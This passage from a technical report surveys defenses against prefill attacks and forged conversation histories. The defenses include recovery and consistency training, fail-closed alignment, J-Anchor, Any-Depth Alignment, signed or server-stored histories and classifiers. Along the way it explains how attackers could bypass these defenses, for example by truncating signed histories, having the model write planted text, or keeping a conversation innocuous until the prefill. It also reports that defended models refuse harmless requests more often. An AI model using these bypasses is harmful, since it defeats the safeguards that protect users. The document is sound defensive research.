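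Anthropic reports no comparison between Sonnet 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which was unavailable for testing before Sonnet 5's launch. Their results in separate documents aren't comparable either, because the company had switched to a different investigator model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, the two models have the same parameters, but Fable 5 has extra classifiers for subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. When the cybersecurity classifiers detect a request on that subject, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. A forged history about cybersecurity could therefore work on Mythos 5 but fail on Fable 5, even though the underlying model is equally vulnerable.

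## Training models to recover from unsafe text in their own turn

Ordinary safety training gives a model little practice at stopping partway through a harmful answer. The most direct remedy is to train the model on answers that begin harmfully and then stop. Qi and colleagues proposed this in the same 2024 paper that measured how shallow safety training is.

### How recovery training works

Each training example combines a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. The assistant turn contains only the first k tokens of the harmful answer, followed directly by the refusal:

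[harmful request] | [first k tokens of a harmful answer] [refusal]

The bar marks where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. With the mystery novels, the assistant turn might read "The murderer turns out to be I can't give away the ending." Researchers have to assemble such sentences artificially.

Training scores the model only on the refusal, which makes refusing more likely even after an unsafe start. Qi and colleagues used ordinary refusals with no unsafe start for half of the examples, and gave the rest an unsafe start of random length, from 1 to 100 tokens.

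A model trained only on refusals might start refusing everything. The researchers therefore added ordinary requests x′, paired with the answers y′ that the model already gave to them. The training minimizes

α · E[−log P(r | x, h₁, …, hₖ)] + (1 − α) · E[−log P(y′ | x′)],

where E is an average over the examples and α is the weight on the refusals. Qi and colleagues set α to 0.2 and used 256 harmful requests.

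On Llama 2 7B, the training reduced the success rate of prefills of 5 to 40 tokens from 42%–57% to 2.8%–4.5%. The success rate of GCG also fell, from 36.5% to 18.4% on one set of requests and from 65.6% to 19.0% on another. GCG is designed to elicit an agreeable opening, which is less likely to lead to a harmful answer after recovery training.

A model might learn to distrust a few familiar openings without learning to recover in general. *INSEP* (2026), which mainly aims to make refusals harder to edit out of a model's parameters, guards against this by picking one of 86 openings at random each time a harmful request comes up in training. It then tests the model on openings outside that pool.

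### Longer prefills and harmless requests

Qi and colleagues' examples contained at most 100 tokens of harmful text. To test longer prefills, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT model to answer harmful requests at length and used the beginnings of its answers as prefills. After a 500-token prefill, a version of Gemma 2 9B with recovery training refused between 47% and 61% of the time, depending on the set of requests, while the original model refused at most 1.3%. The protection weakened as the prefill got longer, which Zhang and colleagues describe as an arms race between the depth of the attack and the depth of the training.

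The harm to ordinary users is harder to measure. In Qi and colleagues' test on general instructions, their model's win rate against an older model fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. But ordinary instructions don't show whether a model has started refusing harmless requests that look harmful. Coalson and Hong tested this with 50 requests from XSTest, a benchmark designed to detect such refusals. The table shows the share that each model answered, including models trained with Coalson and Hong's own method, fail-closed alignment.

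| Model | Original | Recovery training | Fail-closed alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 72% | 30% | 46% |
| Llama 3 8B | 98% | 26% | 92% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 98% | 40% | 88% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 100% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 94% | 98% | 96% |

Recovery training made three of the models refuse most of these harmless requests and had no such effect on the other two. Zhang and colleagues also found no increase in refusals on Gemma 2 9B. On that model, however, the training lowered the average success rate of attacks through the user's message only from 47.5% to 39.6%.

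### Consistency training

Consistency training teaches a model to behave the same way with and without some disturbance, here a prefill. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* first records the model's probabilities for the first token of its reply without a prefill. It then adds the prefill and trains the model so that its prediction after each prefill token moves toward those probabilities. If the model would normally open with a refusal, it learns to start refusing at any point in the prefill.

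The target comes from the model itself, so the method mostly preserves the refusals the model already has. The researchers also mixed in some ordinary refusals to keep the model from becoming more compliant in both cases.

They measured the effect as a difference between two compliance rates:

PAR = P(comply | x, y₁, …, yₖ) − P(comply | x)

PAR stands for prefill attack rate, and y₁ to yₖ are the tokens of the prefill. A hypothetical model that complies with 10% of harmful requests normally and 60% with a prefill has a PAR of 50 percentage points. A model that complied with everything would have a PAR of zero, so PAR means little without the normal compliance rate.

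On 50 harmful requests from outside the training data, PAR fell from 52 points to zero on Llama 3.1 8B and from 36 to zero on Gemma 3 27B. With so few requests, the test could easily miss a remaining success rate of a few percent. The prefills were also fixed, so the test doesn't cover an attacker who revises them after each failure. The Llama model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 59.4% to 58.6%. This small drop suggests the model kept most of its knowledge, but MMLU doesn't measure how often it refuses harmless requests.

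The researchers also tried matching the model's internal states instead of its predictions. This could hardly work, because the model processes the request before the prefill, so its internal states over the request are identical in both cases and there is nothing to correct. One version even raised Gemma's PAR to 80 points.

### Strengthening refusal without training on prefills

In many models, refusal depends heavily on one direction in the model's internal activity, and subtracting it is enough to turn refusals off. Coalson and Hong call such models "fail-open" because one partial failure leads to a harmful answer.

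Their training builds in backups. They find a direction that controls refusal, remove it from the model's activity on harmful requests, and train the model to refuse without it. In the next round they find another direction and remove both. If the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors spanning all the directions found so far, each internal state h becomes

h − QQᵀh.

After ten rounds on Llama 3 8B, removing all ten directions at once raised the share of harmful answers from 0% to 1%. In a comparison version where each round removed only the newest direction, the share rose to 97%.

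Yet this same model did worst against prefills. Across five models, the average success rate of prefills fell from 49.6% to 21.7%. It ended at 5.5% or less on both Gemma 2 models and Qwen2.5 14B, while Llama 3 8B remained highly vulnerable. Several ways to refuse may be of little use if a prefill has already taken the place where the model would normally refuse, but that doesn't explain why the Gemma and Qwen models resisted so well. Coalson and Hong conclude that some models may still need explicit training on prefills.

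Coalson and Hong's tests with attacks on the user's message were demanding, because three of the six attacks were optimized against each defended model. But their prefills came from a standard text, and they didn't test the competing defenses against the prefills. The comparison on harmless requests probably also favors their method, because its training data included 200 other requests from XSTest, whereas Qi and colleagues' recipe uses only general instructions.

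Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Refusal Patterns*, train a model to take on the character of a kind, honest person. They call this safe-role internalization. A stronger model plays the character as it answers questions from personality and values surveys, responds to everyday scenarios that test the same traits, and refuses 240 harmful requests. The trained model learns from these answers without seeing the description of the character.

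The baseline was ordinary fine-tuning on about the same amount of text, with the same 240 harmful requests. Pang and colleagues attacked both versions with one fixed prefill.

| Starting model | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | Safe-role training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 70.4% | 42.6% | 16.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B, base | 75.9% | 65.1% | 23.3% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, base | 59.6% | 41.3% | 19.6% |
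| Qwen2.5 3B, chat | 22.5% | 17.2% | 28.6% |
| Qwen3 4B, chat | 2.0% | 6.7% | 1.9% |

On base models, the method worked much better than ordinary fine-tuning. Of the two models that already had safety training, it made one more vulnerable and left the other about as vulnerable as before. Pang and colleagues suggest that this is because a chat model already has a settled character, which the new character has to displace.

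Safe-role training also produced fewer unnecessary refusals than ordinary fine-tuning, but they were still common. After safe-role training, the Llama model fully answered 54% of XSTest's harmless requests, compared with 30% after ordinary fine-tuning. On Gemma 2 2B, leaving out the everyday scenarios cut the prefill's success rate from 23.3% to 4.4%, but it also cut the share of harmless requests the model fully answered from 42% to 9.6%. Much of the extra resistance may come from the model refusing more requests in general.

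In *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) have the model deliberately write a hidden summary of the answer it would give, even if that answer is unsafe. The model checks the summary against safety policies, then answers or refuses. Writing the summary first is meant to make a disguised request easier to recognize. Like recovery training, this gives the model practice at refusing after harmful text. But the check comes before the visible answer, so a prefill placed in the visible answer might skip it.

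### Checking again during the reply

Other defenses leave the model's parameters alone and intervene while it writes, so anyone running an open-weight model can turn them off.

Zhang and colleagues' method, Any-Depth Alignment, uses their finding that the marker opening an assistant turn can bring back a refusal. At regular intervals, for example every 100 tokens, the software makes a temporary copy of the conversation and inserts the marker. In one version, the model then continues the copy for up to 20 tokens. If it starts to refuse, the original answer ends and the user gets the refusal. Otherwise, the software discards the copy and the answer continues. The other version instead applies a classifier to the model's internal state at the marker.

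The classifier version stopped nearly all harmful answers after prefills of up to 2,500 tokens. Zhang and colleagues also report that it cut the success rates of several attacks made through the user's message from over 50% to under 3%. It worked even on models with weak safety training, where the other version did less well.

Yang, Zhao and Li (2026), in *J-Anchor*, track a model's internal states as it reads a prefill. They use the Jacobian lens, which translates these states into words, to measure how strongly a state points toward words of refusal or words about harm. Both signals weakened as the prefill got longer. By the end, the refusal signal had fallen to about the level seen with a harmless request, while the harm signal was still detectable.

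J-Anchor reads both signals just before the prefill and uses them to set a target for the refusal signal:

target = ρ · max(refusal signal, harm signal)

Signals are measured in standard deviations from the average for harmless requests. If the refusal signal is 1, the harm signal is 2 and ρ is 3, the target is 6. Whenever the refusal signal is below the target during the prefill, the software adds the difference to the model's internal state. Once the model is writing by itself, the software does this only if the signal drops below its original level. Yang and colleagues describe this as restoring refusal, but they set ρ to 2 or 3, so the target is well above the original signal.

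The correction applies only if the signals before the prefill exceed a threshold, which limits its effect on ordinary use. Without the threshold, Qwen3.5 4B's score on a set of math problems fell from 87% to 43%.

On four open-weight models, J-Anchor cut the success rate of a short fixed prefill from 54–89% to at most 5%, and that of 500-token prefills from 82–94% to at most 11.5%. Most of the long prefills still succeeded against three earlier methods that steer a model's internal activity. But on Gemma 4 E4B, pushing the internal state in random directions also cut the success rate to 0.3%, so resistance on that model doesn't depend on finding the refusal signal.

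Any-Depth Alignment was about as effective against these attacks. The defenses seemed to differ mainly in how often they refused harmless requests, but that result depends on the judge. The table gives the share of XSTest's harmless requests refused, according to the main judge and then a second one.

| Model | No defense | Any-Depth, new continuation | Any-Depth, classifier | J-Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
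| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.6% / 6.8% | 40.8% / 11.6% | 8.4% / 6.8% | 7.6% / 7.2% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 12.0% / 9.2% | 37.6% / 18.8% | 60.4% / 12.8% | 16.0% / 15.6% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 6.0% / 4.4% | 48.0% / 20.4% | 40.8% / 4.8% | 6.4% / 6.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.0% / 2.8% | 25.6% / 12.4% | 21.2% / 3.2% | 5.6% / 5.2% |

J-Anchor does far better than the classifier version of Any-Depth Alignment on three of the four models, according to the main judge. The second judge's results show a smaller gap, with the classifier version refusing slightly less often than J-Anchor on all four. The judges may differ in how they treat an answer that the classifier cut off partway.

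The classifier did reduce math scores on Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen3.5 4B, by 3 to 12 percentage points. Those are the two models for which Yang and colleagues had to train the classifier themselves, so it may have been less accurate there. They also ran it every 25 tokens, which gives more chances for a false alarm than running it every 100.

All these measurements of over-refusal used harmless requests without prefills. Developers also use prefills to set the format of an answer, and a defense that makes a model less likely to continue text in its own turn could interfere with this use. A useful test would pair harmless requests with ordinary prefills, such as the opening of a data file, and check whether the model still continues them properly.

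### Attackers who adapt

Testing a defense on a fixed set of prefills shows whether it stops known attacks, but an attacker can search for new ones. Struppek and colleagues found that a prefill tailored to one model can work much better than general ones. The tests described in this section did not include a search for prefills tailored to each defense, so attacks may succeed more often than the reported near-zero rates suggest.

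Yang and colleagues come closest with an automated version of Crescendo that adapts to the defended model. They tried 100 harmful requests on Qwen3.5 4B. J-Anchor reduced the success rate from 28% to 7%, and from 89% to 14% when a 500-token prefill followed the conversation. (Their other attacks on the user's message were optimized against the undefended model, so they test only whether old attacks still work.)

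In the tests that ended with a long prefill, the gate turned on at some point in 84 of the 100 conversations, and only one of those 84 led to a harmful answer. The gate never turned on in the other 16, and 13 of those led to harmful answers. An attacker who knows about J-Anchor would therefore do best to keep the conversation looking harmless until the prefill.

### Why resisting prefills may not protect against forged replies

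None of these tests put a complete forged reply in the conversation history. Crescendo comes closest, but there the target model writes the earlier replies itself. Ackerman and Panickssery's training against many-shot jailbreaking did use complete invented exchanges, but it taught the model to resist a long series of examples rather than one forged reply that leads up to the harmful request.

Recovery training makes a model more likely to refuse partway through answering an openly harmful request. After a forged reply, the model starts a new one, so training needs to raise P(r | u₁, a₁, u₂), the probability of refusing after an earlier exchange and a new user message. The training objective contains no examples with this multi-turn structure.

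Consistency training is also difficult because it needs a clean version of the conversation to copy. With a prefill, the researchers can delete the planted text. But if they delete the forged offer from a Context Compliance Attack, the user's "yes" no longer answers anything, and the model's response to it is useless as a target. Someone would have to write a suitable response or rewrite the user's message as an explicit request.

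J-Anchor measures its signals after the model has processed the forged history. If that history has already made the request look harmless, as the Microsoft study of Crescendo suggests can happen, the signals may be too weak to open the gate. Any-Depth Alignment is more likely to work. Its marker adds little at the start of a new reply, because the reply already begins with one, but later checks could still catch the harmful answer as the model writes it.

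Training against one kind of attack may also help against another. Recovery training made GCG less effective, and consistency training on jailbreaks in the user's message reduced Gemma 3 27B's PAR on a set of prefills from 52 to 34 points. But fail-closed alignment shows that a model can resist nearly all attacks in the user's message and still follow most prefills.

To measure the transfer directly, researchers could train one copy of a model on interrupted harmful replies and another on refusals that follow complete harmful replies, then test both copies on both attacks. The second copy would also need to train on conversations where the user moves on to something harmless after an unsafe reply and gets a normal answer. Otherwise it might learn to refuse any request that follows an unsafe reply.

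## Protecting the conversation record

Training affects how a model responds to a forgery. A provider can also block the forgery before the model reads it, or block a harmful answer before it reaches the attacker. It can keep the conversation history on its own servers, sign replies so that it can detect edits, refuse prefills, or filter the conversation and the output.

### Keeping the history on the server

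When Microsoft published the Context Compliance Attack in March 2025, one of its two proposals was for providers to keep some of the conversation on their servers. The client then sends only its new message, which the server adds to its own copy. In the earlier example about games, the server would already hold the model's answer in favor of indie games, so the user couldn't replace it with one that favors blockbusters.

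Microsoft said that Copilot and ChatGPT were not susceptible to the attack because they work this way. Microsoft inferred this from the products' design, since the published results cover models, not consumer products. The claim applies only to forged histories. A ChatGPT user can still paste an imitated turn into a message or steer a real conversation, as in Crescendo.

The drawback, according to Microsoft, is the cost of storing every user's conversations. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) announced a test feature in November called "message threads", which keeps a conversation on the server so that later requests contain only new messages. Anthropic limits the storage cost by having each thread expire five minutes after its last request and deleting it within an hour of its last use.

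Anthropic presents threads as a way to send smaller requests and get faster replies. Over 50 exchanges, a client that resends the whole conversation with each request sends 2,500 messages in total (1 + 3 + 5 + … + 99), while a client using a thread sends 50. But threads are optional, so an attacker can send an invented history instead. Server storage prevents forgery only if the provider makes it compulsory and doesn't let the client add assistant turns.

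### Signing the replies

Microsoft's other proposal, which it considers more scalable, was to sign the history. The client still stores the conversation, and the provider needs only a secret key to check it. Microsoft doesn't specify a design, but a simple one could use a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag that the server calculates from a text and its secret key, K. Nobody without the key can work out the right tag for a different text.

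Suppose a user asks the model to choose between indie games and blockbusters (u₁), and the model chooses indie games (a₁). The server calculates

t₁ = MAC(K, u₁, a₁)

and sends the tag along with the reply. When the user asks for one final answer (u₂), the client sends u₁, a₁, t₁ and u₂. The server recalculates the tag from the u₁ and a₁ it has just received. If the result matches t₁, nobody has changed the exchange, and the model can answer. If the client has changed "indie" to "blockbuster", the tags differ and the server rejects the request. After the second answer, the server issues t₂ = MAC(K, u₁, a₁, u₂, a₂), which covers the whole conversation so far.

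The tag has to cover the user's messages as well as the replies. Otherwise, an attacker could ask which kind of game costs more to make, get the genuine answer "blockbusters", and move that answer into a conversation about which kind the model prefers. The server also has to reject any assistant turn without a tag, or an attacker could avoid the check by leaving the tag out.

Signing stops an attacker from forging replies, but they can still choose which genuine replies to keep. The tag for a shorter version of the conversation remains valid, so an attacker who gets a refusal can go back to the point before it and try a different message. They can also repeat a question until they get the answer they want. If the model gives that answer 10% of the time, this takes ten attempts on average. Server-stored history has the same weakness if users can edit their messages or regenerate replies.

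### Refusing prefills

A provider can block prefills simply by rejecting requests that end with an assistant message. Anthropic stopped supporting prefills in February 2026, starting with Claude Opus 4.6, and a *Model Migration Guide* for Claude lists the same prefill error for Sonnet 4.6. Later models, including Fable 5 in June and Haiku 5.5 in October, also reject prefills. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* tells developers to use system instructions instead.

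Anthropic's release notes and that guide include no reason for the change. Safety is an obvious possibility, but another is that prefilling a visible answer fits poorly with models that always reason first.

An OpenAI engineer cited safety as the reason the company had no plans to offer prefilling. Kien Do, a developer at the security company Trend Micro, quotes the engineer as telling a developer on OpenAI's forum that prefilling is "so effective, it gets around some of our policy/safety training".

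Do also tested prefills through several companies' services, making 420 attempts per model to get malicious code or the model's hidden system instructions. The attacks succeeded 15.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 8.3% on Claude Sonnet 4, both of which accepted prefills through Google's cloud. None succeeded on DeepSeek-R1 through Amazon's Bedrock service, which rejected every request. But when Struppek and colleagues attacked the same model, at least one prefill strategy worked on nearly every request. An interface can therefore protect customers of a hosted service from a weakness the model still has.

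Do recommends this kind of check. It can disrupt normal use, contrary to Do's claim, because many developers used prefills to control the format of answers. The check also doesn't block forged earlier replies. Do's most effective attacks combined a prefill with an invented earlier turn in which the assistant agreed to answer everything, and an interface that rejects the prefill may still accept the invented turn.

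OpenAI and Google both let developers send earlier replies that the model didn't write. According to Do, OpenAI's own interface blocks prefills. Google accepted them on Gemini 2.5 Flash but rejects them on its newest models.

The same model can also behave differently through another company's service. In Do's tests, Microsoft's Azure accepted requests to GPT-4o that ended with an assistant message, but the attacks succeeded only 1.4% of the time. A service can accept such a message without having the model continue it. If the service closes the turn and opens a new one, the intended prefill becomes a forged earlier reply, and the model can still refuse in the new turn.

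### Anthropic's check on earlier messages

In September 2026, Anthropic introduced a check that resembles Microsoft's signed history but has a different purpose. Developers receive Claude's reasoning in encrypted "thinking blocks" and send them back with the rest of the conversation so that the model can build on that reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the interface now checks that the system instructions, tools and messages before each block have not changed since the model produced it. If they have, the request fails, unless the developer has chosen to have the affected blocks removed, in which case the model answers without that reasoning.

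| Model | Accounts created before August 31, 2026 | Newer accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Check applies | Check applies |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | Check does not apply | Check applies |

On Opus 5.5, developers with older accounts can also turn the error on themselves, according to Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5*.

Anthropic says the check is meant to prevent distillation, which here means training another model on Claude's output without permission. Someone who altered the messages before a thinking block could make Claude reveal the reasoning inside it. Anthropic calls this a common technique in distillation campaigns, which often involve thousands of fake accounts. It applied the check to new accounts first because it saw the most abuse there. It doesn't describe the check as a defense against jailbreaks.

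A history without thinking blocks can apparently still contain forged replies, because the check works by comparing each block with what came before it. In a sample response from Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking*, the reasoning has a signature but the visible answer does not.

Genuine thinking blocks don't rule out a forged reply elsewhere in the conversation. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, also titled *Preserved thinking*, a developer can add an assistant turn from another company's model to the end of the conversation as ordinary text, and Claude's earlier thinking blocks stay valid. An attacker could presumably add a forged reply in the same way, though no one appears to have published a test of this.

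The check also doesn't seem to stop an attacker from deleting a recent refusal. Removing the last exchange leaves everything before the earlier blocks unchanged, so those blocks should still pass.

Encrypted reasoning makes it harder to forge assistant turns that contain reasoning. Zhou and colleagues' invented exchanges worked best when the assistant's turns included reasoning as well as answers. An attacker can't create a valid thinking block, and Anthropic says its interface rejects edited ones when an agent returns the results of its tool calls. The attacker could still put text that looks like reasoning in the visible part of a reply, but the model might treat it differently from real reasoning.

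OpenAI's Responses interface takes a milder approach on GPT-6.2 models, dropping stored reasoning when the earlier history has been edited. Neither company's handling of reasoning verifies that the model wrote the visible replies.

### Filtering the conversation and the output

A filter can work without knowing who wrote the history, but it must check more than the last message, which may be only "Yes, please". Microsoft recommends filtering both a model's input and output as an extra layer of protection, including for models whose interfaces accept forged histories.

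Claude Fable 5 has classifiers that run on the request and again while the model is writing. According to its system card (Anthropic, 2026), the new classifiers detect cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation attempts, and frontier AI development. If one of them flags something in a consumer app, an Opus model answers instead and the app notifies the user. The developer interface blocks the request by default and returns a reason.

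Those subjects probably cover some of the tasks in Microsoft's test of forged replies, such as writing ransomware or a recipe for ricin, but they don't cover others, such as planning a phone scam. For those tasks, protection depends on the model's training and the provider's other safeguards. Filters can also miss harmful text on the subjects they cover. In Miao and colleagues' tests, about half of the forged-reply attacks on GPT-4o got past each of two filters.

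A stricter filter would catch more attacks but also block more legitimate requests. Suppose 100 of every million requests are harmful, and a filter catches 90% of these while wrongly flagging 0.5% of the rest. The filter would block 90 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones. Anthropic acknowledged that it put coverage ahead of precision to launch Fable 5 sooner.

Anthropic's billing policy suggests that false alarms are still a problem in cybersecurity. In September, the company resumed charging for requests that its classifiers refuse before the model writes anything, but only in categories where it measured few false alarms. These include biology and frontier AI development but not cybersecurity.

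### What happens to legitimate edits

Many developers write or edit assistant turns for ordinary reasons. A common reason is to show the model examples in which an invented user asks a question and an invented assistant answers in the desired format. If a provider rejected every reply it hadn't signed, it would reject these examples too. Developers could put them in the system instructions instead, though the model might not follow the format as closely.

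Summaries are a bigger problem for agents that work for hours. When a conversation gets too long, the developer's software often replaces the older messages with a summary. Anthropic thinks this is probably the most common reason developers have to change their software for the new check. Anthropic's alternative is to write the summary itself and return it in a signed block, which the client sends in place of the older messages. This is close to Microsoft's proposal, since the provider authenticates text that the client stores. It works for summaries because the provider can write them, but it wouldn't work for examples a developer has made up.

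Developers also need to remove passwords or personal data from old messages. Anthropic tells them to delete every thinking block after the first place where the removed text appeared. The model then continues without that reasoning, and Anthropic warns that this can make it generate much more text. For software that regularly edits the history, the company recommends deleting blocks only as a temporary solution. To change instructions or tools, developers can add a message partway through the conversation instead of rewriting its beginning.

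Some of these edits were already costly. Providers often keep a processed copy of the start of a conversation for reuse, and an edit makes that copy useless from the edited point onward. Anthropic therefore advised developers in 2025 to clear enough old tool results at once to justify the lost savings. Leaving the history alone makes requests cheaper and faster, so developers have a reason besides security to cooperate.

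Signatures make it harder to move a conversation between providers, because one provider can't check a signature made with another's secret key. Public-key signatures would let anyone check a reply, but providers would have to agree on a format and trust each other's systems. If a provider instead skipped this check for replies from other providers' models, attackers could claim that their forgeries came from one of those models.

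Enforcement is also inconsistent. OpenRouter, a gateway that sends requests to many providers, says that whether an edited history causes an error on Fable 5.1 depends on which provider serves the request. It advises developers not to rely on edits succeeding.

A less disruptive option would be to accept unsigned replies but label them as unverified. Worked examples and imported conversations would still function, and companies could train the model to give unverified text less authority. This would depend on the model following the label, but Ye and colleagues found that a text's style can influence a model more than its label does.

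### Open-weight models and genuine histories

None of these defenses binds someone who runs an open-weight model, because that person controls the software that would enforce them.

Microsoft suggests building signature checks into the model itself, so that it refuses any history with an invalid signature, but this would be hard to enforce on a model running on someone's own computer. The model would need a key to sign its new replies, and the owner could extract the key and sign forgeries. If only the developer had the key, the model's own replies would have no valid signatures, so it couldn't hold a normal conversation. The owner could also try to train the check away. A company hosting an open-weight model for others can enforce the checks on its customers, as Amazon does with prefills.

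Even on a closed service, an authentic history can contain an imitated turn. If a user's message includes invented dialogue, the signature would confirm that the user sent the message and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the dialogue took place. The same is true of tool outputs. In many agents, the developer's software runs the tools and reports the results, so the provider can record what it received but can't tell whether it is true. If a tool retrieved a web page with text that imitates the model's reasoning, that text would be an authentic part of the record.

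An attacker can also get the model to write the planted text. A user might ask the model to repeat the sentence "I prefer blockbuster games", then refer to that sentence as the model's opinion. The sentence would have a valid signature because the model wrote it. This should be harder with openly harmful text, which the model may refuse to repeat. But the forged reply in a Context Compliance Attack can be a fairly mild statement and an offer to say more.
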